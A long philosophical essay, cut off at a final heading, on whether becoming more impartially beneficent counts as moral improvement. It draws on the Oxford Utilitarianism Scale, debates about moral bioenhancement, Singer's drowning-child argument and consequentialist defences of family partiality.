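# Whether Strengthening Impartial Beneficence Counts as Moral Improvement

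## What impartial beneficence is and what would count as improving morally

Impartial beneficence is the disposition to promote other people's good according to their need and how much they would benefit, without regard to how close they are, what group they belong to or when they live. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who acquires more of it becomes morally better. Utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century to Peter Singer today, place it at the centre of ethics. Many of their critics think that morality permits, and sometimes requires, a concern for family, community and self that strong enough impartiality would erode.

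Suppose a woman has 3,000 dollars to spare. Her brother has lost his job and will lose his flat unless she spends it all on his rent until spring. The same money would buy operations abroad that save the sight of thirty children she will never meet. Judged only by need and benefit, the children have a much stronger claim. If she pays the rent anyway, she shows partiality, which means giving more weight to oneself, or to people one has a connection with, than to others whose needs are just as great.

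Many people would not think less of her, and some would say she had to do it because she has a special obligation, a duty to particular people that comes from a relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts such duties with natural duties, which we have towards all persons simply as persons. Special obligations extend beyond family. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) includes duties to oneself, to dependants and to those to whom one has made commitments.

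Philosophers also describe this contrast in terms of reasons. The fact that thirty children will go blind is an agent-neutral reason, meaning that it applies to anyone who can help. She also has an agent-relative reason, which her neighbour lacks, because the man is *her* brother. These examples show the basic idea, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes three main ways of drawing the distinction, not all of them compatible. Critics of consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong, often appeal to special obligations because the theory has no room for agent-relative reasons.

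Impartial beneficence also differs from generosity and courage. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) describes someone who would risk death to save a drowning child but sees no reason to give up an affluent life. A soldier who dies for his country also makes a great sacrifice, but it is partial to his own side.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Psychologists measure impartial beneficence mostly by asking people what they think morality demands. Earlier research on utilitarian thinking relied on trolley problems, in which one person must die so that several can live. Kahane and colleagues objected that these dilemmas test only whether people accept instrumental harm (harming some people to produce a greater good) and reveal little about concern for distant strangers. They collected 94 statements, sent them to eleven moral philosophers of differing views, including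 Singer, and then asked 960 people online about a revised set of 77. They used factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together, to help cut the list to nine. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Five of the nine statements make up the impartial beneficence subscale. One is that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them. The other four are about instrumental harm, and one of them is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if that would yield the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

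In utilitarian theory, impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm belong together, since anyone who aims only at the greatest total good has to accept harm that serves it. Scores on the two had a correlation of 0.75 among 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation), but only 0.04 and 0.14 in two samples of lay people. Empathic concern correlated positively with beneficence (0.33) and negatively with acceptance of harm (−0.16). Psychopathic traits were associated with acceptance of harm and had no reliable link to beneficence. If the two scores were combined, a callous man who would sacrifice anybody could therefore get the same middling total as a woman who has donated a kidney to a stranger but recoils from killing one person to save five. This is why Kahane and colleagues recommend reading the subscales separately.

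The separation is imperfect, because people who scored high on beneficence also judged the killing in trolley-style cases somewhat less wrong. But the link was weak, so it seems a person can become more impartial without becoming much more willing to hurt anyone.

Few people score high. Kahane and colleagues validated the scale on a sample of 282 lay people, who averaged 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for harm, both below the midpoint of 4. Only 16 per cent averaged 5 or more on beneficence. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) cites similar averages, 3.88 and 3.38, from a study of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries.

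A beneficence score measures moral opinions, and a person can agree that she ought to donate a kidney without donating one. The score also combines different kinds of opinion. Three of the five statements concern giving up one's own leg, kidney or money, one compares failing to help with doing harm, and only one concerns favoring close people over distant ones. Kahane and colleagues suspect that partiality to oneself and partiality to one's circle have different psychological sources. So a woman's score could rise because she gives her own claims less weight, with no change in how she ranks her brother against the children.

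### Three ways to become more impartial

Suppose the woman gives a weight of 1 to herself, 0.8 to her family and 0.05 to strangers, for a total of 1.85. If each counts as a single claimant with the same needs, and she divides what she has in proportion to these weights, her family gets 0.8 ÷ 1.85, or 43 per cent. She could become "more impartial" by raising the weight for strangers to 0.2, lowering her own to 0.5, or lowering her family's to 0.3.

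| Change | Weights (self, family, strangers) | Self | Family | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.8, 0.05 | 54.1% | 43.2% | 2.7% |
| Strangers raised | 1, 0.8, 0.2 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Self lowered | 0.5, 0.8, 0.05 | 37.0% | 59.3% | 3.7% |
| Family lowered | 1, 0.3, 0.05 | 74.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |

When she raises the weight she gives strangers to 0.2, she cares about her family exactly as much as before. Their share still falls from 43 to 40 per cent, because strangers now get more of a fixed sum. An observer who saw only her spending might wrongly conclude that she had come to love her family less. She can keep their share at 43 per cent if she also lowers the weight she gives herself to 0.85, since the total then stays at 1.85.

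Giving her own interests less weight does surprisingly little for strangers. Nearly everything she gives up goes to her family, whose interests she still weighs sixteen times as heavily as a stranger's. She has become less selfish, but she is no more impartial between her brother and the children than she was before.

Critics of impartiality fear the change in which the woman lowers her family's share. Kahane and colleagues recall Dickens's caricature of it in *Bleak House*, Mrs Jellyby, who is obsessed with helping a remote African tribe and shows little concern for her own household. The ratio between family and stranger falls from 16 to 6, so on that measure the woman is far more impartial, even though strangers gain one percentage point and she gains twenty.

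Strangers end up with 3.7 per cent whether she cuts her own weight or her family's. A researcher who measured only her donations could not tell whether she had become less selfish or colder toward her family. Real people do not have fixed weights, and someone who wanted to do the most good by her own weights might give everything to one claimant instead of dividing it. But anyone who claims that greater impartiality makes people better or worse needs to say which of these changes they mean.

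### What has to get better

They also need to say what about her has to improve. In the recent literature on moral enhancement, which means deliberately bringing about moral improvement, philosophers disagree about what should change.

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defines moral enhancement in terms of motives. A person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that one could reasonably expect to give her better future motives, "taken in sum", than she would otherwise have had. So if a mother's new concern for strangers weakens her love for her child, the change counts as moral enhancement only if the gain outweighs the loss. Douglas also notes that more sympathy would improve a person who feels little of it but probably not one who is already overwhelmed by it, and that the best motive for a judge may be the wrong one for a parent. He does not claim that better motives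 give a person a better character or necessarily lead her to act better.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two of the best-known advocates of biomedical enhancement, say in a passage quoted in *Rage against the authority machines* that a moral enhancer must strengthen your disposition to decide and try to do what you think you morally ought to do. This disposition is closer to resolve than to concern for others. If a woman is convinced that family comes first, strengthening it would make her pay her brother's rent more promptly. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that effective enhancement presupposes moral reasoning, so she would still have to work out what she ought to do, and might get it wrong. Harris (2016), their long-standing opponent, discusses in *Moral Blindness* the difference between ensuring an improvement in morality and simply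 making people more motivated to be moral.

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu defined moral enhancement more specifically, as strengthening altruism and making people just or fair. They included justice partly because altruism alone favours some people over others, as *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* explains. So even they do not equate more altruism with more impartiality. In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, Schaefer (2014) objects that such a definition builds in moral views that many people reject.

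Schaefer wants the definition to cover conduct as well. He points out that a utilitarian could count as an improvement anything, even fear of embarrassment, that makes a rich man give vast sums to efficient charities. *Rage against the authority machines* takes the opposite view, that rewards, punishments and mere conformity cannot by themselves make anyone a better moral agent.

Better character requires traits that last and appear across many situations, so one generous month is not enough, even if the motives were excellent.

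Improving morally does not always make a person better off. Zohny (2018), in *Moral enhancement and the good life*, imagines a woman called Beneficent who takes a drug to become a better person. At first she is kinder and happier. Then she gives away more and more of her time and income, loses touch with friends and family, sells most of her furniture, donates a kidney and cries herself to sleep over the suffering of others. Zohny is willing to call the drug a moral enhancer, but thinks the most important thing for people to know about it is that it will destroy their lives. A defender of partiality could deny that Beneficent was still improving morally by the time she lost her friends.

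### When moral theories disagree

Who is right about Beneficent depends on which moral theory is true. A classical utilitarian holds that everyone's welfare counts equally, so a woman who weights strangers at 0.05 has made a mistake, and moving the figure upwards corrects it. Someone who believes in special obligations may welcome that change and still regard a fall in the family's weight as a plain moral loss. Douglas considers a Kantian position on which only reasoning, as an exercise of the will, can be morally good or bad. On that view a mere rise in sympathy improves nobody. (He finds this implausible.)

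One way around the disagreement is to look for changes that would count as improvements under every plausible moral theory. Douglas offers two likely candidates, weaker aversion to certain racial groups and weaker impulses to violent aggression, because these emotions are usually bad motives in themselves and interfere with good ones. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, would instead improve the processes by which people reach moral judgments. This avoids taking sides, but it leaves open whether someone who reasons better will become more impartial.

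The bioethicist David DeGrazia has worked out the appeal to agreement most fully. He distinguishes improvements in motivation, in insight into what is right, and in behaviour, and asks how anyone can identify an improvement when people disagree widely about morality. He answers that public policy should stick to points on which reasonable moral views overlap. The views he considers reasonable range from socialism to libertarianism and moral conservatism, and include consequentialist, duty-based, virtue-based and feminist theories that grant persons some sort of moral equality, but exclude neo-Nazism and apartheid. He admits that he has no fully satisfying definition of "reasonable", and adds that parents and schools face the same difficulty whenever they teach children values.

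Cruelty easily passes this test. DeGrazia lists sadism, along with weak will and impulsive violence, among the defects that all reasonable people can recognise. No reasonable view values pleasure in another's pain, and losing all of it would not be going too far.

Impartial beneficence is a harder case because DeGrazia's method has to consult people who disagree about it. He classes strong partiality towards one's own community as a conservative value and an impartial, inclusive view of humanity as a progressive one, and he considers both outlooks reasonable.

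They do agree about the extreme case. His list of defects includes significant prejudice against the interests of outsiders and an inability to focus on unpleasant realities such as starving children. A woman who gave strangers no weight at all would probably fall short morally on any reasonable view. It is less clear where prejudice ends and ordinary partiality begins. A progressive might call a weight of 0.05 indifference. A libertarian might say she is entitled to it as long as she harms nobody, and a conservative might worry more about whether 0.8 is enough for her family.

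Giving more to strangers also differs from giving up cruelty because it leaves less for someone else. When a sadist reforms, nobody loses anything they had a right to, but people who accept special obligations think the family may have a claim on those three percentage points.

DeGrazia gives competent adults, and parents acting for their children, more latitude in choosing moral enhancements than he gives the state. A progressive, for example, could choose to become more compassionate toward the needy than some libertarians would think best. That permission doesn't show that the change would make her morally better. Anyone who thinks it would has to defend impartiality against rival views that DeGrazia would call reasonable.

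## The case that wider concern is moral improvement

Singer tries to argue for impartiality from premises that people who put their families first can also accept. He wrote *Famine, Affluence and Morality* in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people in East Bengal destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each. Donations so far totalled about £65 million.

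### The drowning child

The argument runs as follows.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving up things that matter far less, such as new clothes they do not need for warmth.
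4. So they ought to give the money away, and it is wrong of them not to.

Singer illustrates the principle with a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial beside a child's death. Singer says it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away. Nearness may once have been a good reason to help neighbours first, since a helper could see what they needed, but relief workers can now direct aid to refugees in Bengal almost as well. A crowd of idle onlookers does not reduce the man's duty either. If everybody gave £5, the refugees would have enough, but most people will give nothing, so anyone who gives more than £5 prevents more suffering.

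Singer thinks people should keep giving until a further gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. They would then live much like the refugees, a condition Zohny's Beneficent was approaching when she sold most of her furniture. Singer also offers a weaker principle, on which we must prevent very bad things only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In a later postscript, he stood by the stronger principle and agreed with a critic, John Arthur, that the weaker one is too easy to evade, because someone can believe that dressing fashionably is morally significant without being obviously irrational.

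But distance and relationship are different things. Singer compares a neighbour's child with an unknown Bengali, both outside the helper's family, so the comparison shows at most that distance doesn't matter. If the woman's brother moved to Bengal, he would be as far away as the thirty children who need eye operations, but he would still be her brother. A father who sees two children drowning and saves his daughter first isn't treating distance as important.

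Singer's principle does not settle what the father should do, because Singer counts doing something wrong in itself among the sacrifices that can excuse a person from helping. A believer in special obligations can say that abandoning a brother is wrong in itself. She could then accept the whole argument and still pay his rent, though she would have to explain why one man's flat is comparable in importance to thirty children's sight. She has no such excuse for buying a coat she does not need. Singer's case is therefore much stronger against luxuries than against family loyalty.

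Singer's argument is also about conduct. A donor could meet his demand by setting up a standing order on payday, without feeling any more for strangers. The essay inspired Toby Ord and Will MacAskill to found Giving What We Can, where 11,189 people have pledged to give a tenth of their income, and a pledge can keep donors giving in months when they feel nothing. Concluding that people need better motives requires a further premise that Singer does not argue for, either that stronger concern is the most dependable source of aid or that someone unmoved by a child's death has a moral fault even if she donates on time.

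### The point of view of the universe

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick tries to show why one person's good should count as much as another's. He argues that a person's good on the whole is made up of what is good at different moments, and that no moment counts for more merely because of when it comes. He then treats each person's good as part of a larger whole, the universal good. From the point of view of the universe, he says, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's, unless there is special reason to expect more good in one case than in the other.

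He adds that a rational being must aim at good generally, not just at part of it. From these two claims he deduces that each of us must give any other person's good as much weight as our own, except where it is smaller or where we are less sure of recognising or achieving it.

Someone who believes in special obligations can accept that, from an impartial point of view, no person's good matters more than another's. A woman can put her brother before a stranger without thinking that his good matters more, because her reason for helping him is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on his being her brother. She does reject Sidgwick's claim that she must aim at good generally, but he offers little support for it beyond saying that it is evident to him.

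Sidgwick imagines asking a "plain man" whether it would be right to seek his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, with no gain to anybody else, and is confident that the man would say no. But if he had asked whether the man might put his daughter's happiness ahead of a stranger's, the answer might well have been yes. The test supports giving oneself less weight, which is different from giving one's family less. Sidgwick also thinks that prudence, which egoists accept, rests on its own self-evident principle, which complicates even the case for giving oneself less weight.

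Singer relies on a related idea when he replies to Arthur, who held that we may give our own interests extra weight simply because they are ours. Singer objects that moral judgments must be impartial or universalizable, meaning that they apply to everyone in the same position. But "everyone should help their own brother first" applies to everyone. Sidgwick himself says only that two people may not be treated differently *merely* because they are two different people, and he allows differences in their circumstances to justify different treatment. Being someone's sister looks like such a circumstance. To exclude it, Singer needs an argument that kinship is morally irrelevant, and universalizability does not supply one. (Sidgwick also thought that, in practice, even people who aim at universal good should chiefly look after those closest to them.)

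### One sufferer and a hundred

A person who puts her family first can still make moral mistakes about strangers. It is worse for thirty children to go blind than for one, however much either matters compared with her family's needs. Yet in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) think that our sympathy is likely to stay at about the same level whether one person is suffering or 10 or 100 are, although helping a hundred may take a hundred times the effort. If sympathy moves a donor to give 100 dollars in either case, a single child receives the full amount, but each of a hundred children receives one dollar.

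Psychologists have reported that concern can even fall as the number of people in need rises, an effect they call compassion fade. *Compassion Fade* (2014) reports that feeling and charity are greatest for a single child in need. *Investigating the Effect of Compassion Fade in Volunteer Tourism* describes similar work by Kogut and Ritov, who found that a group of victims arouses less compassion, less distress and a weaker intention to help than a single victim does.

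Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, offer the explanation that people who value something by feeling pay little attention to how much of it there is, while people who value it by calculation attend to the amount. In one of their tests, which used rewards instead of victims, monetary value affected people's responses less when the reward was music books, which arouse feeling, than when it was cash. The effect was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in responses (90 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 5 per cent). FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Feldman and Tam repeated the study in 2021 and found an effect of about 1 per cent (0.3 to 3). The atlas classes the outcome as mixed. A small effect with music books modestly supports the explanation, but it falls far short of showing that people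 feel the same about one dying child as about a hundred.

If the explanation is right, stronger sympathy would not solve the problem. A donor whose sympathy doubled might give 200 dollars to help one child and still give only 200 to help a hundred. She would do better to consider how many children need help. Persson and Savulescu say that people who think hard about the larger group can come to feel somewhat more sympathy for it, provided they have not already used up all their sympathy on the people closest to them.

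Many defenders of partiality could welcome adding up strangers' claims, since doing so does not require anyone to care less about a brother. But the brother may still lose help with his rent. The woman in the earlier example gives her family a weight of 0.8 and a stranger 0.05. The claims of thirty equally needy strangers add up to 1.5, nearly twice her brother's, although she cares no more about any one of them than before. She can avoid this result only by denying that special obligations can be weighed in this way, in which case many small claims need not add up to a reason for breaking one.

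### Small groups and powerful tools

Persson and Savulescu think evolution explains why sympathy is so narrow. Human beings lived for most of their 150,000-year history in small, close-knit societies, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. People benefited from caring about kin and those they cooperated with every day, but anyone whose altruism extended to all strangers would have risked exploitation by free-riders. In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) describe the resulting concern as "stratified", strongest for close kin, weaker for acquaintances and almost absent for strangers.

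Common-sense morality also fits life in small groups with simple tools. People feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and less responsible still when many others contribute. If a whole village wears out a lawn by occasionally walking across it, nobody feels to blame. Such feelings did limited damage in those conditions.

Technology now lets people help or harm others across the world and centuries into the future. If obligations grow with this power, people in rich countries now have obligations that their inherited motives are too weak and narrow to meet. Persson and Savulescu call this a mismatch between our technological and moral capacities, and it also underlies their fears about human extinction.

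In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), Persson and Savulescu point out that we can still learn about morality from the Buddha and Socrates, whereas the physics of their day is obsolete. This is weak evidence of how far morality has lagged behind science, because old moral teaching might still be useful if much of it was right, however well or badly people have followed it since. The gap between what rich countries profess and what they give is stronger evidence. The United Nations asked them decades ago to give 0.7 per cent of GDP in aid, and Persson and Savulescu noted in 2017 that only a few had done so.

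Partiality's evolutionary origin does not show that it is a mistake, because the sympathy that Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen also evolved. They accept that whether an inherited attitude is justified is a further question. They also distinguish kinship from race, which is never a good reason to care less about someone. If morality permits people to favour their families, kinship is a good reason to care more about someone, up to a point, and nepotism means favouring family beyond that point.

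A mismatch between power and motives also may not call for better motives, since governments could tax people and punish polluters whatever anyone feels. Persson and Savulescu reply that voters who care little about the global poor will not elect governments that impose such laws. If they are right, their reply supplies the link between aid and motives that Singer's argument lacked. But voters may not need impartial beneficence to support these laws. A man who would always put his daughter first can still think it unjust to flood a stranger's fields, and that belief might be enough to make him vote for a carbon tax.

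### What Persson and Savulescu propose

Persson and Savulescu propose strengthening both attitudes in their definition of moral enhancement: altruism, the desire that things go well for others for their own sake, and the sense of justice, the desire to do what one thinks just or fair. They include justice partly because the greatest total of well-being could leave some people much worse off than others. Drugs, brain interventions or genetic changes would supplement moral education and legal reform. They call the proposal cautious, and for now they ask for research. They admit that people could misuse such methods, that the methods would not be enough alone, and that nobody yet knows whether safe and effective ones will be found.

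Strengthening these attitudes does not determine whom they should cover. Persson and Savulescu think we must use moral reasoning to decide that, and to decide whether justice consists in desert, rights or equality. They think such reasoning rules out race and sex as grounds for caring less about someone. They also favour extending altruism to all sentient beings, though they recognise that this is much more controversial.

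The reasoning matters a great deal in the woman's case. Suppose a drug only doubled her altruism, raising the weight she gives her family to 1.6 and the weight she gives a stranger to 0.1. She would divide her money exactly as if she had halved the weight she gives herself, and nearly all the gain would go to her family.

Persson and Savulescu accept that merely boosting altruism can lead to poor moral decisions. They cite oxytocin, which may increase sympathy only toward members of one's own group, and they know of no drug that would make people's concern more even. But they disagree with their critics Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, who attribute the whole problem to misdirected concern. Persson and Savulescu argue that many people also have too little concern. Even after argument has removed a barrier such as racial prejudice, these people's altruism may be too weak to extend to those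 the barrier excluded.

Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to become fully impartial. In 2019 they conceded that biomedical enhancement, even combined with imagination and sound reasoning, "could not reasonably make" our concern for strangers as strong as our concern for those near and dear to us. "Reasonably" could mean that equal concern is out of reach or that it would be wrong to aim for it. They probably mean the former, since they doubt that argument or social pressure could make parents impartial between their own children and other people's, and they leave open whether such favouritism is justified. On either reading, they are defending giving strangers more weight than we do now.

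### Agar's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2013) that biomedical attempts to improve moral motivation significantly will almost inevitably make people morally worse. He does not object to the goal, and grants that we might deal much better with climate change if a treatment could give everyone the moral psychology of the environmentalist Rachel Carson. But he thinks it unlikely that any pill will directly produce better judgments or motives. Instead, it would strengthen particular components of moral psychology and upset the balance that normal moral judgment depends on. For example, an official who became far more altruistic but no fairer might be more willing to find a job for his nephew.

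In *A question about defining moral bioenhancement* (2013), Agar separates treatment that brings someone up to a normal human level from enhancement that goes beyond it. A patient with anaemia who injects the hormone EPO is having therapy, while a healthy cyclist who injects it is enhancing himself. Agar's worry therefore applies less to giving a callous man ordinary sympathy, which would restore a balance, than to giving an ordinary man several times the usual amount, which might destroy one.

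Persson and Savulescu want to bring most people closer to the level of those who already care most. Such people exist, so great altruism and sound judgment can evidently go together. But one of their examples, Matthieu Ricard, has cultivated compassion through decades of Buddhist meditation, which may also have developed other capacities. Someone who became compassionate by taking a pill might lack those capacities.

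In *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?* (2015), Nicholas Drake replies that strength in one component of morality need not make judgment worse, since a person may just be strong in that one aspect. Persson and Savulescu answer instead that enhancement must go together with reasoning. This works only if reasoning can guide the stronger feeling. But they describe our preference for kin as largely insensitive to rational persuasion, and if argument has so little influence on sympathy at its present strength, it may have no more influence on sympathy that a drug has doubled. They can point out that argument has already helped to persuade most people that race and sex are morally irrelevant. However, they also say that many people only pay lip service to human equality, and a change in what people profess is poor evidence that reasoning could control a much stronger altruism.

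## Defences of partiality on impartial grounds

In 1793 William Godwin, a forerunner of the utilitarians, imagined a fire in which you have time to save either a great public benefactor or your own mother. Godwin chose the benefactor, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my". Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, notes that philosophers now tell the story more often as an argument against impartiality. But many who agree with Godwin that everyone's good counts equally reject his advice, because they think people who favour their families usually do more good than people who try to treat everyone alike. If they are right, strengthening people's impartiality might make things worse, even by impartial standards.

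### Two levels of moral thinking

Sidgwick separates the goal of morality from the method of reaching it. Even if everyone's good counts equally, it does not follow that people should spread their help evenly, because the total good may be greater if they concentrate on helping those close to them.

In the twentieth century R. M. Hare developed this idea into a theory of two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, where people spend most of their lives, they follow settled habits and feelings. At the critical level they ask which habits and feelings would have the best results. A mother whose son has a fever should simply look after him, but on a calmer day she can ask whether it is good that mothers respond this way. Philosophers call this approach indirect consequentialism, the view that we should have whatever motives and rules produce the best results, even if these do not aim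 at those results.

Sidgwick gives several reasons for thinking that family affection passes the test. People get their most intense and valued pleasures from it. They take the trouble to find out what those they love really need. Relatives and friends come to expect help and are hurt when none arrives. Nobody can buy a friend's advice about a private trouble. Children also need years of care, which people in Sidgwick's day commonly believed only families could provide.

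He also thinks that most people can feel strong affection for only a few others, and that if they suppressed it, they would have only what Aristotle called "a watery kindness" for humanity in general, too feeble to compete with self-love. This is the most important of his reasons, because it implies that strangers too would lose if people loved their families less. But it is a psychological conjecture, and he gives no evidence for it.

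Another of Sidgwick's reasons is weaker now than when he wrote. He says that most people lack the power or knowledge to do much good to more than a very few, so their benevolent impulses should be similarly limited. The woman with 3,000 dollars can pay for thirty eye operations on another continent. If people's concern should match what they can do, hers should extend much further than Sidgwick thought suitable for most people of his time. He would probably accept this, since he says that all these reasons can be outweighed, and that people should train their feelings to counteract affection where it conflicts with the general happiness.

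### Dividing up a general duty

Goodin explains special duties as general duties that a community has shared out among its members. Suppose a swimmer is drowning in front of hundreds of people. If they all dive in, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. It works better to appoint a lifeguard and have everyone else keep clear unless she is plainly incompetent. Patients likewise do better with their own doctor than if every doctor in the hospital divided his time equally among them all. Goodin suggests that children, too, may need a particular champion to develop well.

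A lifeguard's duty belongs only to the lifeguard, but all its moral force comes from everyone's duty to save people from drowning. Goodin says the same of his main subject, a state's duties to its own citizens. Such duties therefore give way when the division of labour breaks down. If a clerical error leaves a patient on no doctor's list, every doctor in the hospital becomes responsible for him. Goodin thinks that states are jointly responsible for refugees in the same way, and that a state with too few resources for its people has a claim to more. He concludes that in the present world it is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong to put compatriots first.

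The thirty children resemble the patient on nobody's list, because the parents and government responsible for them cannot or do not pay for their operations. The woman's brother is an adult, and in many countries he could turn to the state for help with his rent. On Goodin's account, her duty to him may well be weaker than her duty to the children.

Goodin sees that his theory could have a worse implication. Well-off Swedes know that the welfare state will feed their children if they don't, so the theory might require them to send all their own food to starving people in Africa. He replies that one of our more important duties is to press for the whole community to help, instead of each trying to do everything alone. But parents could campaign for foreign aid and send the food as well, and if the campaign failed, people would still be starving. He could more convincingly have gone back to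 his remark about champions, since a welfare office that provides meals still cannot easily replace a parent.

### What a parent knows

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, defends devotion to family by arguing that people should choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. People know their friends and relatives much better than they know strangers, so they are more likely to succeed in helping them.

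Suppose a mother can try to give her child 10 units of benefit. She knows him well, so her chance of success is 0.9. With the same effort she could try to give a stranger 10 units, but she would be guessing at what he needs, so her chance would be 0.5. The expected benefit is 9 units for the child and 5 for the stranger, so she should help her child, even though his good matters no more than the stranger's.

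Now suppose that with the same resources she could give a distant stranger a 0.5 chance of gaining 500 units. The expected benefit is 250 units, nearly 28 times the 9 units she can expect to bring her child. Knowing her child even better would make little difference, since he would gain only 10 units if she were certain to succeed. Her better knowledge makes helping him the better choice only if the stranger stands to gain less than 18 units (18 × 0.5 = 9). When the stranger stands to gain 500 units, helping her child is better only if her chance of helping the stranger is below 1.8 per cent.

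Jackson also takes the agent's character into account. A donor may lose interest in a distant project and leave it unfinished, which lowers its chance of success, but that chance would have to fall very far to change the result. The mother could add Sidgwick's other considerations, such as her son's disappointment and the damage to their affection. These would have to be worth more than 241 units, about 24 times the benefit he misses. That is believable if she would be abandoning him, but not if she would only be skipping a second birthday present.

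Knowledge is also something she can pay for. She may know nothing about eye disease, but a surgeon does.

Michael Smith (2009), in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a case of partiality that better knowledge cannot justify. Bloggs can give 100 dollars to his child or to a stranger. He believes that the stranger would benefit slightly more and that the consequences would otherwise be identical. He gives the money to his child. Few people would think worse of him, but Jackson's argument cannot justify his choice, because Bloggs believes the money would do more good if given to the stranger.

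### The devoted husband

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, looks at a person's whole way of life instead of one choice at a time. He describes two husbands. The first, John, takes excellent care of his wife, Anne. When a friend remarks on this, John explains that people should help when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might well be hurt to overhear this explanation, which is very close to Jackson's argument.

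Juan, by contrast, says he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. He defends his marriage in general terms only when the friend asks about the needier people he could be helping. He says the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who needed help most. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out.

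Railton suggests that Juan is a "sophisticated consequentialist", someone who is committed to living the life that in fact does the most good but does not assume that he must calculate to live it. Railton compares such people to a tennis player who wins more often once he stops thinking about winning and becomes absorbed in the game. Juan acts for Linda's sake, but he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life was morally indefensible.

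Even so, Juan will sometimes act wrongly. He and Linda work in different places and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip to see her. He knows the fare could have gone to Oxfam towards a well in a drought-stricken village, and that this would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton says the trip is wrong. Yet Juan may still have the best character open to him. A man capable of staying at home and giving the money to Oxfam would have been less devoted to Linda, and might have grown cynical and self-centred and done less good over his lifetime.

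So if Juan became more impartial, his conduct that week would improve, but his character might get worse. Whether his character would get worse is an empirical question, and Railton offers a plausible story about it but no evidence. Many people may be able to love their wives and still put off a visit when a village needs a well.

### One thought too many

Bernard Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he rescues her because she is his wife *and* because morality permits a man to save his wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". She might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. (Williams also complained that utilitarianism cuts people off from their own projects, but that concerns the self more than love.)

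*The Alienation Objection* sets out two utilitarian replies. The first, from Railton, is that utilitarians can have motives that are not explicitly utilitarian. The second is that concern for the general good can include direct concern for each individual. A man who wants everyone to flourish can want his wife to flourish for her own sake, rather than as a means to a larger total. But he would care about everyone else just as directly, so this concern gives him no reason to rescue her first.

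Railton's reply is a better account of motives, since Juan would rescue Linda without thinking about policy. Railton also shows that non-utilitarians can sound cold. When Lisa thanks her friend Helen for seeing her through a depression, Helen answers that Lisa deserved it, and that it was the least she could do after all Lisa had done for her. Helen is thinking about duty and reciprocity, and Lisa may find this as chilling as Anne would find John's explanation.

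Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, think that Railton has misplaced the problem. The kind of relationship two people have depends partly on the conditions under which they would end it, so Juan's marriage may be defective even if his motives are not. Railton points out that all real commitments have conditions, and that people often stay together partly because of each other's moral character. But if Linda left Juan because he had become cruel, she would be responding to him, whereas if Juan left Linda because he could do more good by living differently, his reason would have little to do with her, and she might be unable to change it. Cocking and Oakley are right that this is a strange condition on a marriage, though Juan is unlikely to leave for a small gain if he buys the train ticket even when he knows about the well.

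Even if Juan never leaves, Railton's theory may give the wrong reason for his devotion. It implies that he is right to put Linda first only because, and only to the extent that, the world goes better when people live as he does. Most husbands would say that a wife's depression is a reason to go home whether or not marriage is good for the world.

Railton does answer a related charge. As Smith puts it, using Derek Parfit's terms, critics say that consequentialism is "indirectly collectively self-defeating" because if enough people tried to maximise the general good, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would be worse off. Railton imagines a demon who inflicts terrible punishments on humanity unless people follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, but consequentialism could still be true. In the same way,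 it could be true even if people did more good by not using it to make everyday decisions. But this does not show that the general good gives Juan his reason to go home.

### Relationships as reasons in themselves

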